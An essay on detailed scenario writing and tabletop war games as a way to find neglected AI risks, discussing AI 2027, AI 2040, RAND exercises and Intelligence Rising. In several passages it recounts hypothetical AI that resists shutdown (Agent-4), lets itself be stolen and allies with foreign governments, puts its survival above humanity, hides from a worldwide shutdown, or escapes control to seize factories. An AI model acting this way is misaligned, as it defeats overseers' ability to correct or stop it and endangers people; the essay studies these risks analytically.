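# Detailed scenario writing as a way to find neglected AI risks

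## What scenario writing is, and what counts as finding a neglected risk

Scenario writing is the practice of describing one possible course of future events in detail, usually with dates. Writers may use a scenario to explore what could happen or to forecast what will, but they do not claim that every detail will come true. Military planners took up the practice after the Second World War, and large companies followed. Since about 2019, researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have also written scenarios, ranging from vignettes of a page or less to documents of many thousands of words.

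People write some AI scenarios to persuade and others to help with planning. A further claim, which is harder to check, is that working out a whole story reveals dangers that abstract argument misses. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) write in *AI 2027*, probably the best-known AI scenario so far, that filling in the full story alerts them to "important questions or connections we hadn't considered or appreciated before". If they are right, scenario writing is a way to find neglected risks. Testing the claim requires a careful definition of what counts as finding one, because a vivid story about an old worry can feel just like a discovery to a reader who is new to it.

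### Scenarios, forecasts, threat models and fiction

A probability forecast gives the odds of a defined event without describing how it would happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. A scenario adds details that these forecasts leave out, such as which company gets there first and what governments are doing that year, but each added detail makes the scenario less likely to come true.

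A scenario can differ from its writer's own forecast. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander (2025) explained that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI taking off moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing the scenario. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander's own median was later, and he suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Readers evidently missed this, since the team added a note to the scenario in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings".

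A threat model is a causal account of how harm comes about. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reserve the term for cases with an adversary who intends the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the term because it implies an adversary, and some AI risks have none. Many AI safety researchers use the term whether or not there is an adversary. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, give an example with one. A would-be terrorist asks an AI system to suggest a lethal chemical that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory, produces it and spreads it through the New York subway on a winter morning, when gloves and a mask don't attract attention.

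AI companies also keep chains like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that pairs each catastrophic outcome with a "threat scenario" listing the steps that lead to it, and recommends that developers publish more of the causal pathways so that outside experts can check them. Such a threat model starts from the harm and includes only the steps that lead there. Someone writing a full scenario also has to decide what else is happening that month, including things they hadn't planned to look into. That extra work is the main reason to hope that a scenario will turn up something new.

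In 2021 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote a vignette about "Pepi", a hand-sized disk that people carry around in 2025 and that sees and hears everything they do. Pepi recommends the omelette, works out that there is time for a smoothie if its owner tries on only one more shirt, and advises starting with the positives before criticizing what a man said to his mother. A list of the risks of personal assistants might well include "overreliance", but it would not show how ordinary it is to move from advice about breakfast to advice about other people's families.

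Fiction does not have to be plausible. A teacher can use *Black Mirror* to get computer science students talking about ethics, even if the US government would realistically have intervened early in the plot. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) accordingly separates mainstream entertainment from draft vignettes, which their writers revise for realism in response to comments. The distinction is loose. Carpenter and colleagues mention cybersecurity specialists who recommend *Ghost Fleet*, a war novel whose writers consulted widely on military technology. Sarma and colleagues credit science fiction with exploring cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed.

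### From nuclear planning to AI 2040

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young defense analyst at RAND, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. According to the magazine strategy+business, Leo Rosten, one of the film people Kahn knew in Southern California, suggested calling them scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell's scenarios, dates the company's first exercise of this kind to 1967.

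AI scenario writing developed on internet forums, where Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early landmark. The forum LessWrong now has a category for such writing, *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, which it defines as narratives that illustrate potential catastrophes, often to make abstract risks "more tangible and relatable". Under that definition, a story illustrates a risk that someone has already identified.

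Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited people to an AI Impacts event where they would spend two days writing "plausible future histories of the world" and critiquing one another's. A typical objection would be "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The writer would then revise the story, and the group would critique it again. Kokotajlo and Grace ran the event online on June 25 and 26, 2021, after a small trial some months earlier. The forum post *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* credits the idea to John Salvatier and says newcomers need neither literary merit nor realistic views about the future.

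AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists what its organizers hoped to gain. They wanted to check that abstract views about AI, including both extinction stories and proposed safe outcomes, have at least one plausible concrete version. They also wanted better intuitions, a range of examples to reduce bias, and a chance to notice recurring themes. The list doesn't explicitly include finding unknown risks, though noticing recurring themes comes close. The method was to revise each draft until complaints about realism died down. This favors plausible stories, and it is easy to object that something is hard to believe, so a real danger that sounds odd could easily disappear in revision.

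During the workshop, Kokotajlo wrote the first half of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that appeared that August. *AI 2027* followed in April 2025. By June 2026 the UK government was on the second version of its own scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which gives policymakers five "plausible and stretching" futures against which to test their assumptions. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, describes the American and Chinese governments acting to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

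These last three answer different questions. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) uses an older division of scenarios by whether they answer what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *AI 2027* answers the first, with predictive accuracy as its stated goal. The British set answers the second, and *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", answers the third. Barnett and colleagues also hold that scenarios do not predict the future, which fairly describes most of the tradition but not *AI 2027*.

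### Alignment, intelligence explosion and internal deployment

Three ideas turn up in nearly all of these stories. The first is AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. This is difficult because developers train these systems rather than program them line by line. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, then to follow instructions, and then the company trains it on a written set of rules and principles. The company cannot look inside the model to confirm that it has adopted those rules. *AI 2027* explains that a model may have a robust commitment to honesty, or it may have learned to be honest only about the sort of thing its examiners can check. The two could look alike in testing.

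An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that happens once AI systems do the research that improves AI, because better systems speed up the research that produces still better ones. *AI 2027* measures this effect with a multiplier. At 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027. It counts only progress from better methods, not from extra computing power. Research can still run into diminishing returns, but a higher multiplier means it does so sooner. If human researchers would have reached that point after five to ten years, a company with a multiplier of 100 would reach it after 18 to 37 days. How far this feedback loop can go is disputed, but early examples of it exist. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first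 model that was "instrumental in creating itself".

Internal deployment means a company uses a model in its own work before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. Sarma and colleagues separate the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date when it reaches widely used products. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain uses its new model, Agent-1, to speed up its research while customers still have the older Agent-0. This matters for safety because a company could be speeding up its research with a model whose alignment nobody can confirm, while hardly anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

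### Discovery, sharpening and dramatization

A neglected risk is a serious danger that, at a given date, gets little work relative to its importance. The date matters because a danger that nobody studied in 2021 may have several teams working on it five years later.

A risk can also be neglected after someone has imagined it. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. Storytelling moves events from the first group to the second. In their mathematical model, every imagined event is recorded in full detail and never forgotten. In real literatures, imagined events can be forgotten or recorded incompletely. For instance, a commenter on the 2021 workshop announcement posted a vignette in which AI makes persuasive ideologies easy to produce. Neighbors fight small civil wars, research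 institutions fill up with ideologues, and society struggles to make computer chips as good as before. That future has been in the "imagined" group ever since, but it is easy to miss in the comments, and its being there doesn't show that anyone has worked on it.

A scenario can help find a risk in more than one way, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose someone publishes a story set in 2029, when most hospitals let AI agents order their drugs and all the agents run on the same model. One Tuesday they all read the same mistaken report of an antibiotic shortage, and each orders three months' supply. By noon these orders have used up the wholesalers' stock and caused a real shortage.

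Nobody can tell from the scenario alone whether the story of AI purchasing agents causing a run on supplies is a discovery, a sharpening or a dramatization, because that depends on earlier work. It is a *discovery* if a thorough search finds no earlier mention of the risk or question it raises. It is a *sharpening* if researchers had already warned, in general terms, that copies of one model will make the same mistake at the same moment. In that case, the story adds a mechanism, a time scale of hours, an actor nobody had considered (the wholesaler) and perhaps a remedy, such as a cap on sudden orders. It is a *dramatization* if a pharmacy journal had described the whole sequence two years earlier, including the cap, and the story adds only a nurse staring at an empty shelf. This makes a known risk vivid without adding to the analysis.

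The first check on a claim of discovery is a search for earlier dated work. A single older document describing the risk refutes the claim. A search that finds nothing supports the claim but doesn't prove it, and the support is weak if the search covered only academic journals. Sarma and colleagues observe that writing about AI timelines appears mostly in blogs, forums and forecasting platforms, and the same is surely true of much writing about AI risk.

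Evidence of when an idea arose comes from drafts or testimony. An author may have worried about a risk for years and then written a story around it. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play governments, companies or AI systems and decide each step in turn), comments from more than 100 people, and experience at OpenAI. An idea in the finished text could have come from any of these, or from the writing. The team's remark about noticing new questions is presumably honest, but it is general. A dated draft without the idea, followed by one with it, would be stronger evidence, ideally with a note of what prompted the change.

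Later research or policy shows whether the find made a difference. For sharpening, the follow-up should use the detail that the scenario added, as when a regulator consults wholesalers about order caps and cites the story. Dramatization may lead to even more follow-up than discovery, because a vivid story can attract money and attention to a danger that has been widely recognized for a decade. The story has then helped to end the neglect of a risk that other people found. Timing alone proves little in any of these cases, since a regulator may have been worrying about antibiotics anyway.

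### What "reliably" requires

A handful of confirmed discoveries would show that scenario writing can find neglected risks, but judging its reliability also requires counting the serious risks that writers missed and the false alarms they raised. For example, a collection of scenarios might raise 40 risks, of which 5 prove serious, during a period in which 10 serious risks come to light altogether. The writers would have caught half of the serious risks, and seven of every eight alarms would have been false. That might be an excellent result if checking an alarm takes an afternoon, but a poor one if it takes a research team a year. The method's value also depends on what the same people would have found in the same time by some other method. Carpenter and colleagues show that, on their model's assumptions, repeated rounds of storytelling and estimation beat estimates from observed history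 alone, though history alone is a weak baseline for dangers without a precedent.

Misses and false alarms are both hard to count. A miss comes to light only when the event happens or someone else thinks of it, so any count of misses is provisional. Counting only harms that have already occurred invites what Carpenter and colleagues, following Nassim Taleb, call the Lucretius problem, which is assuming that nothing worse can happen than what already has. False alarms are hard to count because a danger that hasn't arrived may still come, or people may have prevented it. A scenario can also get details wrong without raising a false alarm. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story and admitted to keeping steps that seemed implausible because he had nothing better. An alarm is false when examination shows that the risk's mechanism does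 not work or that something already in place would stop it.

Which scenarios are counted also matters. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios and found only 10 whose main aim was to anticipate threats and risks. The main aim of another 22 was to learn what users and other affected people wanted, so it would be unfair to count those as failures for missing a danger. Counting only the scenarios that people still remember would be the opposite error. AI Impacts did not choose its vignettes systematically, and it lists only some of those that its project and similar efforts produced, so a full count cannot be made from the public collection, even for 2021.

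## Writing a future history period by period

A future history is a scenario that its author writes forward in time, treating the earlier periods as settled. Kokotajlo described the method in *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if all of it had happened, and continued in the same way. His standard was that he should know of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible. He constantly had to stop and ask himself what would realistically come next, which showed him how little he could foresee. He had meant to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or something equally final, but he admitted when he introduced *AI 2027* that he had "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

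### From trend lines to decisions

The first few periods can draw on measurements. For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores. One important input came from METR, an organization that tests AI systems and tracks the length of the coding tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2024, and every 4 months after that.

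Extending such a trend requires judging the shape of the curve. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double just under six times between April 2025, when the scenario came out, and March 2027. An AI that started with one-hour tasks would then manage tasks of about 54 hours, a bit more than a working week. In the scenario, AI can by then complete tasks that would take a person years, because the authors expected each doubling to take less time than the last. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said he thought the doublings were getting faster, though METR's tests had become too easy to show it clearly.

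The team also had to correct its model. In July 2025 it moved the median date for a "superhuman coder" a year and a half later. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task as well as a top company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. In December the team replaced a graph because it had generated the curve incorrectly. Mistakes like these are much harder to find in a story that isn't based on a model.

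Trend lines are less useful from 2027 on, because AI in the story has begun to speed up the research that they describe. AI 2027 therefore projects faster progress than the trends alone would suggest. It also says that the last stretch, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats humans at everything, could go up to five times slower or faster than written. The story then depends increasingly on people's decisions.

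For those decisions, the writer takes each actor in turn and asks what it wants, what it knows and what it can do. The answers build on each other, as in one strand of *AI 2027*. In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the leading American company's model, but perhaps only once, because the company will then tighten its security. It therefore waits for a better model, which it steals in February 2027. The American president orders cyberattacks in return. They do little immediate damage, because China has spent the previous months moving much of its computing power to one protected site and cutting it off from outside networks. An author who had skipped 2026 could have chosen either outcome for the cyberattacks.

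### Why write forward

Kokotajlo observed in 2021 that most authors begin with an ending and arrange the story to reach it. If the story has to end with machines in charge, the government may do nothing simply because the plot requires it, whereas an author writing forward has to find a reason for the inaction. The difference matters for finding neglected risks because working back from a known catastrophe may well reveal new routes to it, but is unlikely to reveal a catastrophe the author had never thought of.

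Writing forward can also miss dangers that are unlikely in any given year, however bad they are and however likely they become over a decade. Kokotajlo told the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare in August 2026 that *AI 2027* follows the team's best guess, at each moment, about the most likely continuation. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-five chance of happening each year. In any single year it probably won't happen, so a writer who follows this rule strictly will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in five years is about 67%.

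### How the AI 2027 team worked

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it all again. In a scenario like this, a change to the events of 2026 can alter everything after it, so revising a draft may take longer than starting over.

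Other people also contributed to the scenario, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The forecasting company FutureSearch independently estimated when the main advances would come, how fast AI would improve after that, and how much money the leading company would make. Hundreds of people reviewed the text, including Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of current AI methods. The team offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who persuaded them to change the story substantially, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the prose.

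The team starts its war games in April 2027 of the story, which it considers the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves. In some games the governments let the leading company take over, and a few games end in a third world war. The games therefore provide a range of outcomes for the years in which trend lines are least useful.

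The authors say they weren't aiming for any particular ending when they wrote the first one, in which the AI race continues. They wrote the second, in which the leading company slows down, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and it took them several attempts. Because they were working largely toward a chosen outcome, the second ending can show that they found a hopeful path they considered believable, but it is weaker evidence about where things are heading. Even the first ending wasn't completely free of this problem, since by the second draft the authors knew how the first draft had ended.

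### Scenario scrutiny

Writing forward can also test a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how someone with a policy proposal can try to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, and look for the point where they can't plausibly continue.

Some proposals turn out to be nearly empty. A supporter of "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI may have no idea who would vote on what. The post calls appealing phrases like this applause lights. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. People may suggest retraining as a response to AI because earlier waves of automation moved workers into new kinds of jobs. But in a story where AI takes over all office work, the displaced workers look for manual jobs while automated researchers develop robots that can do those too.

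A proposal may also stop where the difficult part begins. Many American strategies aim to beat China to human-level AI. The writer Gwern, whom the post quotes, asks what happens then. Suppose the US wins and has a year before China catches up. It could hack Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy a year of fast growth and do nothing. Anyone writing the scenario has to choose one, and the goal of winning the race doesn't determine which.

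Other proposals miss the main problem. The post's example is liability, meaning laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. The post adds such a law to *AI 2027* at a point where a company is using a possibly misaligned model to speed up its research fiftyfold, with a Chinese rival two months behind. The company must either continue and risk losing control of the model or stop and give up its lead. Liability might have prevented some risky product launches earlier on, but it does little to resolve this dilemma. The post accepts that liability could still be worth having as one measure among several. As a check, it suggests writing a story in which liability does make the difference, then asking how much the most likely story had to change to get there.

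Scenarios often become too optimistic because an actor fails to follow its incentives. To catch this, the authors ask, "Is the world in equilibrium?" In equilibrium, every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. This is roughly what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. For example, countries that sign an AI treaty would otherwise be racing, so the writer should assume that they are looking for ways to cheat. A reader objected in a comment on the post that tariffs and incoherent export controls show leaders acting on ego or whim. The authors had partly addressed this in a note, which says that actors may fail to serve their own interests, but that the story should then give the reason. That seems right, although a writer could still invent a whim to get a convenient outcome.

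The authors consider a plausible story necessary but not sufficient. They also credit Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, with exploring earlier how to use scenarios to find flaws in AI bills.

### The missing verification technology

A plan can also contradict its own author's forecast, as happened during the drafting of *AI 2040*. This scenario describes "Plan A", a deal between the US and China. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains it, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side can inspect. Customers' conversations stay private, but companies have to publish how they train new models. The two countries also set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts so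 that huge numbers of these AI systems can work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

While drafting, the authors wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They then realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" to an earlier part of the story, named after the American crash program for COVID-19 vaccines. They say the exercise also changed their real-world policy priorities.

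Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) gives examples of what verification technology would have to prove: that a data center is only running finished models and not training new ones, or that the model a company uses for its research is the one that passed its safety tests. It would have to do this without exposing the model or any customer's data. Astral Codex Ten puts the time needed to develop it at one to two years. Writing a story with dates shows that a government would need to start that work a year or two before it wants a treaty, which a list of policies such as "sign a treaty" and "develop verification" can leave out.

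This is better evidence about scenario writing than the *AI 2027* team's general remark about noticing new questions, because the authors describe what the draft lacked, what they added and what prompted the change. Others had already seen the need for verification. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the subject, dates the field to a 2020 paper. In it, researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called for using computer security, hardware and cryptography to make AI development verifiable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) set out the case for checking computing hardware, which advanced AI requires and which is relatively hard to hide.

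Even the idea of a special program has precedents. In July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommended a "Designated Verification Project" to develop technology for checking compliance with international agreements. That same month, Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that verifying what happens in data centers looked possible within a few years with serious effort, and that research done now would improve the prospects for later agreements. The AI Futures Project began spending most of its time on *AI 2040* at about the same time, so these two papers may not have come first by much, though the 2020 paper came first by about five years.

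The scenario therefore made a known need somewhat more specific by giving it a place in a sequence, a deadline and a crash program to meet it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* reaches a similar view of Plan A as a whole, calling it "an old and simple idea" for which the team tries to work out the details. An arms control negotiator would probably have asked about verification at the first meeting. But the episode suggests that people who work on AI policy full-time can want a treaty, and know roughly what technology exists, without connecting the two until they have to put them in order.

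Adding the crash program fixed the inconsistency in the story, but an author can always make such a program succeed, and doing so in reality is harder. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the project's own assessment lists core verification work that is behind schedule or that nobody has started, while the scenario moves on from immature prototypes to mutual inspections. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that the two countries could simply give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. If so, the original draft was less inconsistent than its authors thought. More scenario writing won't resolve this disagreement, but engineering might. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips, and Lucid Computing has a government-funded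 team trying to defeat its equipment and publishing the results.

As a follow-up, Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the scenario's text, has recommended grants to organizations developing verification technology. On July 28, 2026, 19 days after *AI 2040* appeared, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Their request may not have been a response to the scenario, since the companies had just lost control of their own models in a series of incidents that would have been reason enough to make it.

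### Forecasts, recommendations and branches

In *AI 2027*, everyone, including the US government, does what the authors consider most likely. In *AI 2040*, Alexander writes, America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals still have to behave believably and try to cheat when it benefits them. The authors give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance. Critics of a scenario like this have to argue about what would follow if the government did as the authors recommend, because they can't score it by waiting to see whether it comes true.

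By assuming good decisions in Washington, the authors can look for what could still go wrong. For example, they estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, then assume that China hides the rest and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way, so the plan cannot rely on a slowdown that lasts much longer than that.

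They also consider what happens if the deal collapses after the two countries have spent years building data centers. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times makes it ten times faster, so speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. By that estimate, with a hundred times the computing power, a race that would have taken a year before the deal would take about five weeks. A failed pause could therefore lead to a faster race than the one it stopped, a risk that a one-line proposal for a pause would not reveal. To guard against this, Plan A gives each country kill switches for the other's new data centers. As a cruder backup, the US could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

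Despite its detail and a year of scrutiny by its authors, the scenario leaves out some major options. Nothing important happens in it until the US makes a deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret this, because he now thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make a deal with China more likely. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement asked about another missing option, whether the government might just take over the AI companies, since it has legal powers to do so and many voters dislike them.

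A branch keeps most of an existing scenario and changes a few assumptions to see what difference they make. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) branches off from *AI 2027*. The leading company, OpenBrain, now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and its misaligned model, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Agent-4 allows Chinese hackers to steal a copy of it, forms an alliance with China's leading model and later offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. The scenario keeps the dates of *AI 2027*, on the grounds that changing too many variables at once would make the analysis less clear.

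A branch that changed only one assumption would work rather like a controlled experiment, because a reader could trace any difference in the outcome to that assumption. This branch changes two main assumptions and at least three smaller ones: alignment is slightly easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and AI is better at persuading people. When Agent-4 approaches foreign leaders, its persuasiveness may matter as much as its refusal to be shut down. Separating these effects would take several more branches, and the results would still be the same people's guesses about what happens next.

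The branch also contains the timing problem that *AI 2040* avoids. The US government starts spending heavily on verification technology in late October 2027, when it first seriously considers a pause with China. By early November it has fallen behind in the race.

### What the authors say it costs

The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks. A story doesn't show which parts its authors are confident about, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalizes AI "with 38% probability". It also doesn't show which details the argument depends on, so critics and defenders can spend a long time arguing over ones that don't matter. *AI 2027* addresses these problems with footnotes, supplements and expandable boxes, which make it longer. A busy official can take in a list of principles at a glance, but *AI 2027* is about 50 pages long.

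Writing a scenario can also mislead the writer, who may feel surer of their views after writing everything down but still be confused about the parts they didn't work through. The authors think the biggest danger may be anchoring too much on one story, when even their best guess might not be very likely. They recommend policies that would also work in many other futures and want to write a variety of scenarios with different starting conditions.

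Following that advice takes a lot of time. *AI 2040* took up most of the team's time for a year, and when Kokotajlo announced it, he wondered about starting another but added that "these megaprojects take so much time…" The team says that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing, though. One page would probably have been enough to expose the verification gap, because that only requires giving dates for the treaty and for the technology needed to verify compliance.

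## Playing a scenario out with other people

Someone writing a scenario alone decides for every side, so they know what the Chinese government is planning when they write the American response. In a tabletop exercise, different people make these decisions, and they want different things and may be hiding something. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason it runs its own exercises. Because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role, the resulting story is roughly in equilibrium, whereas a lone author has to check for equilibrium one actor at a time. The equilibrium is only rough because a player with half an hour to decide may well miss the best move.

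Players also do things the designer did not plan. In one game under the project's rules, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, then mattered more, because each month's output was a larger share of what remained. If strikes destroyed four-fifths of the world's stock, a month of Taiwanese production would be five times as large relative to the remaining stock. An author could easily write about an attack on data centers without noticing that it makes Taiwan a more tempting target. Both dangers were already familiar, so the game at most added a useful detail about how they are connected.

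A game can also bring out disagreements. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which players advise the US president. They first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on building artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had the same scenario, so the difference probably came from the players. How urgently they wanted to act depended on what they thought AGI was, which people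 can easily leave undefined in an ordinary meeting.

### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another exercise in the same series in detail. The team ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each session takes two hours and requires no preparation from players. Ten to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the national security advisor, who convenes the meeting. Players represent their department's interests but needn't imitate anyone who has held the job. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

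In turn one, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of the players' objectives, the options their fictional staffs have prepared and the likely consequences.

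In all four runs, the players argued about who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act before a possible Chinese move on Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI system that had escaped human control, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation, so players looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

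Turn two takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents carried out the attack with nobody controlling them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories for reasons nobody understands. The players advise the president again. In the debrief, the facilitator asks them to reconsider what they recommended in turn one. Some groups in the series also work backward to identify what the government could have done before the crisis. A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts later compare the notes from different runs.

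Nobody in this exercise plays an opponent, such as China or the AI. The designers wrote the news for turn two in advance, so it stays the same whatever the group decides in turn one. The exercise can show where officials would get stuck, but not how an adversary would exploit that.

### Opponents, secrets and dice

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, players face opponents. It takes four hours with 8 to 14 players, and the project has run it more than 30 times. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. At the start, an American company has just built a superhuman AI coder. China has stolen a copy and is running its own version.

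In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI for an afternoon. A dozen people sat around a conference table, with players in the roles of a US president, a chief of staff and the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable. A dice roll at the start had set the character's values. It wasn't evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival above the good of humanity.

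Games like this become complicated when a player announces one thing and does another. In an invented round, the company's chief executive publicly promises to pause training but tells the facilitator in a note that a small team will continue in secret. The player representing China suspects this and privately orders a hack. The president, who knows about neither, praises the company and offers China talks. The facilitator must then decide whether the hack succeeds, what it reveals and how much of this becomes public before the next round. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes *The Endgame*, a game for about 40 players in which a game master has a similar job, settling the results of the players' actions and deals over three rounds.

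Sometimes the players themselves judge who has won. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which the AI openly went rogue and the players spent a few months unplugging its servers around the world. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmaneuver everyone, so they concluded that they had lost. The game raises a good question about how long a worldwide shutdown would take. But the result rested on the opinion of the players, who were well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials, and players with other views might have declared victory.

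### Races in Intelligence Rising

Researchers from the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed Intelligence Rising, a game with a longer record. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. Typically, four teams play governments, such as those of the US and China, and the companies developing AI.

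Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarizes the main patterns in the games. The companies generally race each other, and they stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying AI that would transform the world. Problems such as misinformation and bias appear well before very powerful AI does. The course of events varies widely from game to game.

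Some of these outcomes probably owe more to the game's rules than to the players. The designers built the game to simulate an AI race, and teams with competing interests and a technology to develop will probably race. Early trouble with misinformation would follow from almost any rules in which weaker AI comes before stronger AI. The companies' double-dealing is better evidence about how people behave, as long as no rule pushed them into it. Military action is somewhere in between, because players choose it, but their choice depends on how heavily the rules penalize a government for coming second.

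The designers also say that concern about military action has been rising. This could reflect changes in the world over those four years or changes in the game, which now has five versions for different audiences, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The game's developers also wrote the paper, so they may have noticed races more readily than games in which nobody raced.

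### Results that the rules built in

Most of the AI Futures Project's games end with superintelligence, and all of them include cyberattacks. Neither result is good evidence about the real world, because AI in the game normally improves at the pace of *AI 2027* and China has already stolen a model when play begins. Dice rolls determine the AI's goals, so the share of games with a misaligned AI mostly reflects the odds the designers chose. The players have more influence over later events, such as whether China invades Taiwan.

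Robot Insurgency's main finding is that the US needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly. The game's design made this finding almost inevitable, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity and made dealing with that uncertainty one of the decisions for turn one. The players contributed more when they asked for things the designers hadn't supplied. For example, the scenario raises the possibility of shutting down digital systems, and in every run players questioned whether the government could do this on a large scale and wanted to know which systems were riskiest. Lacking a better list, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general categories of critical infrastructure.

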